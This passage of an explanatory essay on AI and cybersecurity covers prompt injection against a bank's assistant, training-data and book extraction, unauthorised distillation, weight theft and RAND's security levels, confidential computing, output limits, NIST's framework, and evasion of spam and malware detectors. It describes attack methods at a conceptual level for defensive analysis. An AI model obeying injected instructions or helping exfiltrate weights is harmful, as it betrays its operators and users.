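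That is a small drawback for the bank, but there are others. Someone has to write the rules, and customers will have to confirm more actions. The letter can also still contain false information. If the customer asks the assistant to send a card to the address in the letter, a false address will get through unless a rule forbids it.

### Why one patch is seldom enough

The flaw in the earlier image library example was in one place, and one added check fixed it. A learned flaw has no single location because the model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights acting together. Developers can train the model on known attacks, but this doesn't guarantee that it will resist a differently worded one, and retraining can change previously correct answers.

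Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identify 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems and find that many can only be partly patched. They judge the overall risk to be greatest in training data, since a fault planted there can reach every product built on the model. They advise treating some weaknesses as permanent and relying on monitoring, restricted permissions and records of where data came from.

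They also want security tests to allow for chance, because a language model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. If an injected instruction works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tried it ten times would probably see it fail every time.

### Recovering training data

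Language models memorise some of their training text, particularly text that appears many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some containing people's contact details. The chatbot almost never repeated such passages in normal conversation. Its later training had taught it to answer like an assistant but had not erased the memorised text.

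Longer works can also be extracted. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered almost 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Two other companies' models produced 70% or more without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. The difference suggests that safeguards can make recovery much harder, even when the text may still be in the weights.

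Differential privacy is a stronger defence because it limits what a model can learn from any one record. During training, developers cap each record's influence on the weights and add random noise. The guarantee compares training with a record and without it:

P(result | with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result | without the record) + δ

This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the pixel limit above. A small ε means an outsider who studies the finished model can learn little about whether the record was in the training data. δ allows for a tiny chance that this guarantee fails.

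Google trained a language model called VaultGemma this way in 2025, with ε at most 2, so including any one passage could make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely. Google detected no memorisation when it tested the model, but said that such models were about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The bank could more easily leave customers' letters out of training and have the assistant fetch a letter only when the person asking has permission to read it.

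### Imitating a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Security teams worry about rivals doing it without permission, because a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking into any system. Early in 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this kind of unauthorized distillation. Nevo (2025) presented the case in *The AI Security Landscape* as an example of an attack that RAND had already warned about.

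In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that six companies based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

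Anthropic's figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Limiting each account's use therefore does little, so the company has to look for patterns across accounts.

People disagree about whether distilling another company's model is theft. The distillers obtain answers through the same service as everyone else, and their clearest offences are using false accounts and breaking the terms of service. Critics also point out that AI companies trained their own models on other people's books and websites without asking. It is unclear how much of a rival's progress comes from distillation, because the rival still needs a capable model of its own to start from.

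There is some evidence that defences against copying a model through its outputs help. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the report, describes how Anthropic fine-tuned other models on transcripts of Claude's work, with and without its defences. The defences replace Claude's written reasoning with summaries and use a smaller model to paraphrase the remarks Claude makes between uses of its tools. Models trained on the defended transcripts gained clearly less on coding and hacking tests, though the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic applied the defences only to Claude Fable 5 and described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. With the defences in place, honest customers also see less of how the model reached its answer.

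Model extraction tries to recover a model's actual weights from its answers, whereas distillation produces an imitation with different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. Nobody has publicly extracted a whole large model this way, so an attacker who wants all the weights will probably try to steal the file that stores them.

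### RAND's study of weight theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard work on preventing the theft of model weights. It draws on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 routes an attacker could take, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or using a known, unpatched software flaw. Others involve bribing an employee, breaking into a building or tampering with equipment before it arrives. Nevo, who led the study, gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can take over the computer someone plugs it into.

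The experts scored how feasible each route was for attackers at five levels of ability, from amateurs to the best-resourced state hackers. Eight routes were probably infeasible for all but the top two levels. RAND then described the security needed against each level of attacker, including all the measures needed against the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it demands |
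|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
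| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The levels contain 167 recommended measures. They let a government official ask a company for SL4 without knowing how to configure a server. But the measures are only the minimum that experts thought necessary, and a company could carry out all of them and still have a gap. For example, an attacker could steal the weights from an extra copy left on a poorly protected machine.

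The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, which others considered unrealistic for a company whose researchers work with the weights every day.

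### How long it would take and where developers stand

RAND thought that developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations in about a year if they made them a priority. These include restricting access to the weights and starting an insider threat programme, so a year is a reasonable estimate for much of SL3. RAND suggested that defences against the most capable states would take around five years. SL4 presumably falls in between, and its timing depends heavily on how soon suitable hardware is available.

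The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include security staff from AI companies, has a similar timetable. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, according to its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Developers would not have to adopt SL5 then, but they should be able to do so within six months of deciding to. The draft deals with buildings and chips first because they take years to plan.

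More than two years after RAND's study, the leading developers do not seem to have fully reached SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

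Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic concedes the main point in its August risk report. The company writes that its safeguards are meant to protect against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and that sophisticated insiders and state hackers using previously unknown attacks are out of scope. It adds that no leading developer meets the higher standard.

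Anthropic introduced its own standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. The name is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 limits outgoing data and requires two people to authorise certain actions. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a programme that excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope may fall short of it. Outsiders cannot judge the size of any shortfall. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls on the weights but withholds caveats about six of them.

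An April 2026 case illustrates the risk from suppliers. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off this access the day it found out and that nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the restricted model but not copy it, so the protections closest to the weights worked. It is less reassuring that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip.

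Better security would also slow the companies down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would need to isolate their systems and restrict what employees can see, which could delay new models. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that competition discourages companies from accepting that delay alone. A company also bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals its model, so it will spend less on prevention than would be best for everyone else.

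### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt a model's weights when storing them on disk or sending them over a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

The chip keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that the computer's other software, and even its administrator, cannot read. Before it receives the weights, the chip measures the program it is about to run and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware, a process called attestation. A separate server checks the signature and compares the program with a list of approved ones. The server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks succeed.

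This is particularly useful for models that serve customers. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that training usually happens on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, whereas serving often puts long-lived copies of the weights on rented chips in many locations.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for full use in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among AI security priorities. Despite progress, the draft SL5 standard identifies several gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on protections in the CPU, so a weakness there could expose the model weights. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

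That exclusion is serious when the attacker might be a state. *TEE.fail*, a 2025 academic paper, used a device built for less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory and recover secret attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack requires physical access, so machines that use confidential computing still need guards and locked rooms.

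Another gap is that an approved program might allow two actions that are harmless on their own but together copy the weights out. Current chips do not prevent such combinations. One proposed remedy is to approve whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early-stage format from the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to particular hardware. The format's public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence, not evidence from real chips, so it shows how the format works but not whether it would withstand an attack.

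A more ambitious idea is a sealed device that stores the weights, accepts questions and returns answers, with no command for reading the weights. Banks already use such devices, called hardware security modules, for their encryption keys. But a large model, unlike a tiny key, needs many powerful chips working together. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the device for models, a secure weight module, eighth in importance, and it still has to be designed.

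### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Weights have one helpful property, which is that the file is enormous. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can send out more than 10 gigabytes of weights, however they broke in. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression × data smuggled out per day)

Copying 2 terabytes of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the copying takes 200 days. A thief who can compress the weights to a tenth of their size needs only 20 days. But if customers' answers use nine tenths of the daily limit, the thief again needs 200 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

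But customers need the allowance too. Ten gigabytes is about 1.7 billion English words, or 17 words a day for each of 100 million users. A large service would need a much higher limit or more data centres, each with another copy of the weights to protect. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with nearly no side effects, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

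Later research has tried to get more security from the same allowance. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the fact that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a data centre that compresses its answers can set a stricter limit without sending fewer words. The paper also suggests that the most capable model could answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer.

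Compression also makes model weights easier to steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines ways to make weights harder to compress and watermarks that would help identify a stolen copy. It still describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences.

A thief inside the system might also hide pieces of the weights in what look like normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced the answers leaving the data centre. The aim is to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

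The draft SL5 standard goes furthest, keeping the most valuable weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Staff would have to carry larger amounts out on encrypted drives. The network around the enclaves would have no outside connection, so it could support research inside the company but not a public chatbot. Training one model across several sites might also become impractical. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and the draft largely avoids that problem by disconnecting the model.

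Limits on outgoing data do not protect the knowledge of how to build a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a valuable technique may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass it on in a short conversation. A competitor who learns it still has to pay for training, but may not need to steal the model's weights.

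### Machine learning research and ordinary security engineering

Protecting weights is mostly ordinary security engineering applied to an unusually valuable file, whereas protecting learned behaviour and preventing leaks through a model's answers require machine learning research. RAND lists 38 routes to stealing weights, and only five are specific to AI, including distillation and model extraction. It left out training data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are unlikely to help someone steal weights.

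The SL5 draft has the same split. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses, and takes many of its building rules from those for rooms that hold classified information. These measures are expensive, but engineers know how to carry them out. The draft calls reliable detection of malicious content in training data an open research problem, so it can only require developers to quarantine outside data, screen it by machine and by hand, and pay for more research.

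The split is imperfect. Checking a model's answers for hidden weights requires knowledge of machine learning, and CaMeL gets much of its protection from ordinary software around the model. Better defenses in one area can also encourage attacks in the other. In its August report, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as companies make distillation harder, because thieves will have fewer easy ways to copy a model's capabilities.

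Still, the split is a good guide to hiring. An AI company can hire people who have protected bank vaults or military networks to start securing its weights immediately, but nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection.

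## How to tell which direction a piece of work belongs to

Two questions are enough to sort most work on AI and cybersecurity. Is a model the instrument of the work? And is a model, or what it runs on, the thing defended? The answers give four combinations:

| | The work defends a model or what it runs on | The work defends something else |
|---|---|---|
| A model is the instrument | Both directions at once. A classifier checks documents for hidden instructions before the bank's assistant reads them. | Machine learning for security. A filter catches phishing messages sent to the bank's staff. |
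| No model is the instrument | Securing machine learning. Two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights. | Ordinary security. Staff need a code from their phone as well as a password. |

The questions apply to a piece of work rather than to a whole product, because one product can involve work in both directions. The bank's engineers are doing machine learning for security when they retrain the phishing filter on recent mail, but they are securing machine learning when they stop criminals from using the "report phishing" button to corrupt the next round of training.

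Work counts as using machine learning for security only if a model does some of the security work, such as sorting messages, finding flaws or choosing a response. If an engineer asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of a password policy, the policy is still ordinary security. One way to check is to imagine a clerk doing the model's part. The password policy would work the same, but a system that has to read a million events a day would fail because no clerk could read that many.

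To answer the second question, imagine that the bank deleted every model it owns. Its staff would still need protection from phishing, so the filter defends something other than a model. A rule about copying weights would no longer have a purpose, because it protects the models themselves.

"What it runs on" includes training data, chips and the software that serves a model to customers. A reasonable limit is to count work on shared equipment or software only if someone chose to do it because a model depends on that equipment or software. Without a limit, guarding a power station would count as securing machine learning because models run on electricity, and the category would be too broad to be useful.

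### NIST's three areas

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance for managing security risks. It lists 106 outcomes for organisations to aim for, from knowing their legal duties to recovering after an attack. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that applies the framework to AI. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into three areas.

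Secure means protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data, suppliers and infrastructure. Examples include the AI a restaurant uses to take orders and the AI a power grid uses to balance its load. Defend means using AI for security work, such as sifting alerts, finding flaws in source code or writing incident reports. Thwart means preparing for attackers who use AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* describes the three more plainly as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI.

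Secure and Defend are close to the two directions. Thwart is necessary because the other two areas and the two-question test leave out the attacker's tools. Suppose a criminal clones the voice of a bank's finance director and phones an employee to request an urgent transfer. The bank responds with a rule that staff must call back on a number they already have. The rule neither uses a model nor protects one, so the test classes it as ordinary security. But the bank adopted it because of AI, and a bank with no AI of its own would need it just as much.

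Megas and colleagues argue that AI-enabled attacks differ from other attacks in speed, scale, how easily people can launch them, and how well they adapt. In NIST's announcement of the draft, co-author Barbara Cuthill said that AI was "entering organizations' awareness in different ways" but that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three areas.

The test could cover Thwart with a third question about whether the attacker is using a model, but defenders often cannot answer it. They cannot tell from a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and the same filter may catch it either way. People who attended NIST's working sessions thought it was still worth finding out, because the answer affects how to respond.

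The draft gives mixed support for treating Thwart as a separate area. Its first eight entries deal with governance. Megas and colleagues offer no advice beyond standard security practice in seven of them under Thwart, compared with four under Secure. The one exception under Thwart is a suggestion that organisations may need to reconsider how much risk they will tolerate. The case for Thwart is stronger in staff training, where people who learned to spot phishing by its bad spelling now have to deal with fluent messages and faked video.

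NIST draws the areas as three overlapping circles, with "AI-aware cybersecurity" in the middle. It explains in the draft that each area helps the other two. An organisation that protects its AI systems well gets more reliable AI defences, and one that knows how attackers use AI can prepare its own systems better.

The overlapping circles also have their usual meaning, that some things belong to more than one group. A detector that uses AI to catch AI-generated malware belongs in both Defend and Thwart. But the draft does not distinguish the two kinds of overlap, which makes it hard to predict where it will place some topics. For example, Megas and colleagues put advice on protecting defensive AI tools from manipulation under Defend, although the advice is about defending a model. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft in 144 submissions, and one theme it lists is the need for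 clearer descriptions of the areas and how they relate.

NIST's areas and the test also classify some everyday cases differently. At a workshop in April 2025, NIST (2025) described what became the Secure area as the risks that arise when organisations use AI, including data leakage. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot would be an example. Under the test, a rule against this is ordinary security, because it protects the records and nobody has attacked the chatbot.

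Another difference is in what counts as AI. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave the term undefined, and their examples include expert systems and handwritten rules. Defend could therefore include the intrusion detectors with hand-coded attack patterns that Lee and Stolfo wanted to improve on in 1998. Under the test, those detectors count as ordinary security because they did not learn from data. This difference would matter a lot to anyone counting research on machine learning, but hardly at all to a company looking for advice.

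NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists no later version and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Most of the page now uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", although earlier documents keep their old titles. Only the name seems to have changed, since the page keeps the same three areas and still addresses organisations that use only basic machine learning. It also describes the whole subject using the same two-way split, "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity".

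In the first draft, every entry has a separate priority for each area, and these can differ widely. Understanding legal duties is at the first of three priority levels under Defend, partly because AI can help with compliance and because defensive tools handle sensitive logs, but at the third under Secure and Thwart. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, proposes dropping the ratings from the next draft, partly because the guidance will be used by a variety of organisations and because AI changes quickly. The advice in each area would remain.

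Two other US government documents, both from November 2026, each deal mainly with one direction. NIST's draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2026) covers attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and ways to limit the damage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s report to Congress, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), describes how attackers and defenders use AI as a tool. In one example, an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products. Someone who wants to protect a chatbot should start with NIST's taxonomy, even though the GAO report has the more general title.

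### Adversarial and offensive AI

Schröer and colleagues classify attacks instead of defences. They ask whether AI is the target of an attack and whether it is the means, and they separate attacks on a model from attacks on the software around it. This gives five cases:

| Example | What the attacker targets | Does the attacker use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug in TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning | Software around a model | No |
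| Misspelling words to get spam past a learned filter | A model | No |
| Using MalGAN, a model that generates malware designed to evade detectors | A model | Yes |
| Using DeepExploit, an AI tool that finds and exploits weaknesses, on an AI system | Software around a model | Yes |
| Having a language model write phishing emails | People | Yes |

Adversarial AI covers attacks on models, which in these examples are the misspelled spam and MalGAN. Offensive AI covers any use of AI by an attacker, so MalGAN is both. An attacker can also do one and then the other, for example by jailbreaking a chatbot (adversarial) and then having it write malware (offensive).

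The distinction prevents a common mistake in choosing defences. If the bank hears that "AI attacks" are increasing, it may respond by making its phishing filter harder to fool. That will help against criminals who study the filter, but not against a cloned voice on the telephone, because phone calls don't pass through the filter.

"Offensive" is a slightly misleading word for this category. Schröer and colleagues point out that a defender can use the same tools to test a system, and that DeepExploit's designers meant it for authorised testing. Similarly, a security company could use MalGAN's output to train a better malware detector. The five cases describe techniques, and a technique alone does not show whether anyone is defending anything. The two-question test is about what the work defends, so a reader applying it needs to know who is using the technique and why.

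The scheme also does not cover the phishing filter's ordinary work. When the filter blocks a scam that a person wrote without trying to evade it, nobody has attacked a model or used one to attack. Schröer and colleagues mention such uses of AI as background, but their five cases leave out a large part of machine learning for security.

### Safety and security

Another distinction is between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases this distinction on intent. It defines AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

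They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may change a few characters by accident. To detect this, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the result differs, he knows the message has changed. A checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key as well as the message. Eve doesn't have the key, so she cannot produce the right code for her altered version.

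The same applies to a self-driving car. Engineers can make it safer by testing its cameras in more kinds of rain, but this will not stop a hacker from disabling the brakes. A car can also be secure against hackers and still drive badly in a storm.

Some writers use the words differently. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "AI safety" to early concerns about controlling very powerful future systems, when the aim was to protect humanity from AI in general. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 still classifies malicious use under safety.

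Lin and colleagues want safety and security defined separately but managed together, because a failure of either can cause a failure of the other. An attacker who gets past a chatbot's content filter has disabled a safety measure, and an emergency shutdown system is of little use if a hacker can turn it off. Conversely, an assistant that accepts its input too readily may make mistakes in normal use and also be easier to manipulate.

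Some improvements on one side make the other worse. Training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Publishing more about how it reaches its answers helps people find its mistakes but may show attackers which weaknesses to attack. Separate teams could each make a sensible decision and end up with a worse product, so Lin and colleagues recommend mixed teams and tests that look for both kinds of failure, which is good advice for any company that has to release a single system.

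However, neither the distinction by intent nor the case for joint management determines whether a model is the tool or the asset. The bank's phishing filter and a locked room for model weights both guard against deliberate attackers, so intent cannot separate them. The filter can also create a safety problem while working as a security tool, if it unintentionally blocks honest customers because they write in unusual English.

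Lin and colleagues define AI security as covering only attacks on AI systems, so their definition excludes the filter's main job of protecting people from fraud. Under joint management, a mixed team of safety and security experts would still need to know whether the bank's board wanted a better filter or a better-protected assistant.

### Four hard cases

Training a coding assistant to write safer code, such as code that always checks that an image fits in the memory set aside for it, is machine learning for security. The work protects the programs the assistant writes and the people who use them, and the programs already written would still be safer if the company deleted the assistant. It can look like securing machine learning because the engineers spend all their time on the model, but they are improving the model rather than defending it.

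That answer holds for the job as described, but a similar-sounding job gets a different one. A company that checks its assistant for a backdoor like the one in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments is securing machine learning, because it suspects that someone has tampered with the model. Both jobs reduce the number of flaws in the finished code, so counting flaws would not distinguish them. Oddly, Lin and colleagues' definitions would make the original job AI safety, since a careless coding mistake is unintended, and the backdoor check AI security.

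A deepfake detector clearly belongs to machine learning for security. Suppose a bank uses a model to check whether the finance director on a video call is genuine. The model is the tool, and the bank's money is what it protects. A model also produced the forgery, but that doesn't change the classification, because the attacker's tools are not part of the test. In NIST's scheme, the detector would belong to both Defend and Thwart.

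The bank could also use the detector at login, where a recognition model checks customers' faces on camera and decides whether to let them in. There the detector protects the model from forged faces, so the work belongs to both directions. Readers can tell this from where the detector is installed, without guessing the bank's motives.

Some work belongs to both directions. For example, an AI agent might find a flaw in the software a company uses to serve its models, which loads the weights, receives customers' requests and returns the answers. If the company then repairs the flaw, the work uses machine learning for security because an AI agent found the flaw, and it also secures a machine learning system because the models run on that software. This classification is clear for software that exists only to serve models.

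The direction is harder to determine for software with many uses. Model servers may rely on the same compression library as web browsers and games. If an agent finds a flaw in that library while searching open-source software in general, the repair protects models only incidentally, and the work is best described as machine learning for security. If an AI company had the agent search that library because its servers depend on it, the work belongs to both directions, even though the code, the flaw and the repair could be identical.

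Purpose also matters after the agent finds the flaw, because its operator might keep the flaw secret and use it to steal the weights. Schröer and colleagues would classify this with a friendly test, since in both cases an AI tool is attacking the software around a model. But under the two-question test, the work is no longer defensive.

The hardest of the four to classify is a measurement of how well a model can hack, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. Such a test neither uses the model for defense nor defends the model, so applying the two questions literally would classify it as ordinary security, which is unhelpful. The classification depends on what people intend to do with the result.

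A bank might use the score to choose a model for finding flaws in its own software, which would make the measurement part of machine learning for security. A developer might use it to decide how heavily to guard the model's weights, since a thief could do more harm with a model that is better at hacking. The measurement would then support securing machine learning. A government might use it to warn hospitals that they need to install patches faster. That is preparation for AI-enabled attacks, so it belongs to Thwart, not to either of the two directions.

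One score can serve all three purposes, and the testers may not know in advance who will use it. Conference organisers and others who file such work under a single heading have to either go by its stated aim or create a separate category for measurements.

A model may also be the suspected attacker, which fits neither direction neatly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) considers both harm from a system's unintended actions and attacks on such systems.

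### One field or two

The argument for strict separation is mainly practical. The two directions need different people and succeed in different ways. A better phishing filter reduces fraud, while better protection for model weights guards against a theft that may never be attempted. Lin and colleagues argue that a clear line between safety and security helps funders direct their money and governments choose suitable rules. The same reasoning applies at least as well to the line between machine learning as a security tool and as an asset to protect, because funders who confuse the two can spend a whole budget on the wrong project.

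A broad label can also make an unsolved problem look solved. In the NIST draft, Megas and colleagues wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever they had found nothing specific to AI. According to NIST, some commenters objected that this phrase can obscure how AI systems differ. They argued that prompt attacks, the theft of model weights and risks in training data go beyond what standard controls can handle. They are clearly right about prompt injection, since a bank could follow every standard practice and still have an AI assistant that follows an instruction hidden in a letter.

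One argument for a single broad field is that the work has much in common. NIST's example is that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. People who advised on the draft repeatedly asked NIST to build on existing practice instead of inventing a new discipline. NIST also heard that security chiefs are already overloaded, and that security and AI specialists share little training and use different terms for the same things. Dividing the two groups further could make these problems worse.

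Participants in a January 2026 workshop told NIST that AI agents might need special treatment in all three of its areas. An agent can search for flaws on a company's behalf, be misled by a hidden instruction while doing so, or be used by a criminal. A team that studied only one of these situations would miss much of what it needed to know. Gekker and colleagues' agenda for the field uses a similarly broad definition of AI security.

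The encryption example is a good reason to let ordinary security engineers protect weights, but it does not show that those engineers have much in common with the data scientists who train phishing filters. The argument from agents is better, because the same system raises both sets of problems.

NIST's plans fall between the two positions. It wants to keep a single framework but replace the disputed phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." The new wording makes it clearer what NIST looked for and did not find. However, under the definition NIST prefers for it, an organisation's existing security programme is still sufficient for AI systems in those cases. NIST also considered rating how far AI changes the usual security considerations for each entry, as minimal, significant or substantial. These ratings would have shown for which outcomes a separate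 field is justified, but NIST prefers to publish the guidance without them.

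## Where the two directions meet in one system

Criminals can fool, exploit or steal a model that defends a bank. The people who use machine learning for security then have to work on the same system as those who secure machine learning, and progress by one group can help the other or undo its work.

### A spam filter through several rounds

The junk mail filter that Sahami and colleagues built in 1998 is simple enough to work through an attack on it by hand. It multiplies the evidence from each feature and blocks a message only when the odds of junk exceed 999 to 1. Suppose a scam contains three words that are each 20 times as common in junk as in legitimate mail. If junk and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts and no other feature affects the odds, they are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1, and the filter blocks the message.

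The spammer then misspells one of the words. The filter has no data on the misspelling and ignores it, so the odds fall to 400 to 1. That is still a 99.75% probability of junk, but it is below the filter's threshold, so the message gets through.

Staff report the message and the bank retrains the filter. Honest people hardly ever use that misspelling, so it is now stronger evidence of junk than the original word was. If it is 100 times as common in junk as in legitimate mail, the odds that the same message is junk rise to 40,000 to 1.

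Next the spammer adds ten harmless words, each twice as common in legitimate mail as in junk. This divides the odds that the message is spam by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds fall to about 39 to 1, and the message gets through again. Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment automated the search for such words by training a second filter on the first filter's responses.

The bank can retrain again, but the filter will then block some honest senders. Once the training data contains enough padded spam, the ten words count as neutral and the spam's odds return to 40,000 to 1. A genuine offer from a pension company that uses the three original suspicious words and the same ten harmless ones had odds of about 8 to 1 before the retraining, so it arrived. Its odds are now 8,000 to 1, and the filter blocks it. A spammer who pads messages with enough everyday vocabulary could get a lot of legitimate mail blocked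 this way, which is the kind of attack on availability that Barreno and colleagues warned about in 2006.

A padded message is both a new kind of spam and an attack on the model, and the bank responds to both by retraining. Protecting the model also requires checking the retraining itself. For example, staff can test each new version on a fixed collection of legitimate mail and discard the update if it blocks too much of that mail.

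### Malware that still has to work

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier may change any pixel as long as the changes are small. With malware, the size of the change hardly matters, because nobody compares the program with an original. But the altered program has to run, and it has to do the same harm as before. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which is about Windows malware, expresses this as a search among permitted changes. Slightly simplified, the attacker's problem is:

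find T = (T₁, …, Tₙ), with every Tᵢ ∈ A, such that f(T(z)) = harmless

Here z is the original malware, f is the detector, and A is the set of changes that preserve the program's behaviour. T(z) is the program after the attacker makes changes T₁ to Tₙ in order. The requirement that every change belong to A replaces the limit ε on each pixel.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out what this requirement involves. The attacker must have a practical way to make each change, and the changed program must pass tests showing that it still behaves as the original did. It should also look believable to an analyst who opens it. The changes must survive any automatic clean-up before the detector examines the file, such as the removal of unused code.

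These conditions are hard to meet because a detector usually works from a summary of the program. A typical Android detector uses a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages. An attacker may calculate that changing one "yes" to "no" would fool the detector, but then has to find a working program that matches the new list and still does the harm. Such a program may not exist. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives this gap between features and programs as the reason malware detectors are much harder to attack than models in many other fields.

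Adding features to malware is easier than removing them. An attacker can insert code that requests another permission, but removing the text-message permission might disable the part of the malware that steals money. So a common method is to copy fragments of code from legitimate apps into the malware. Each fragment brings all its features, so the attacker cannot pick them one by one.

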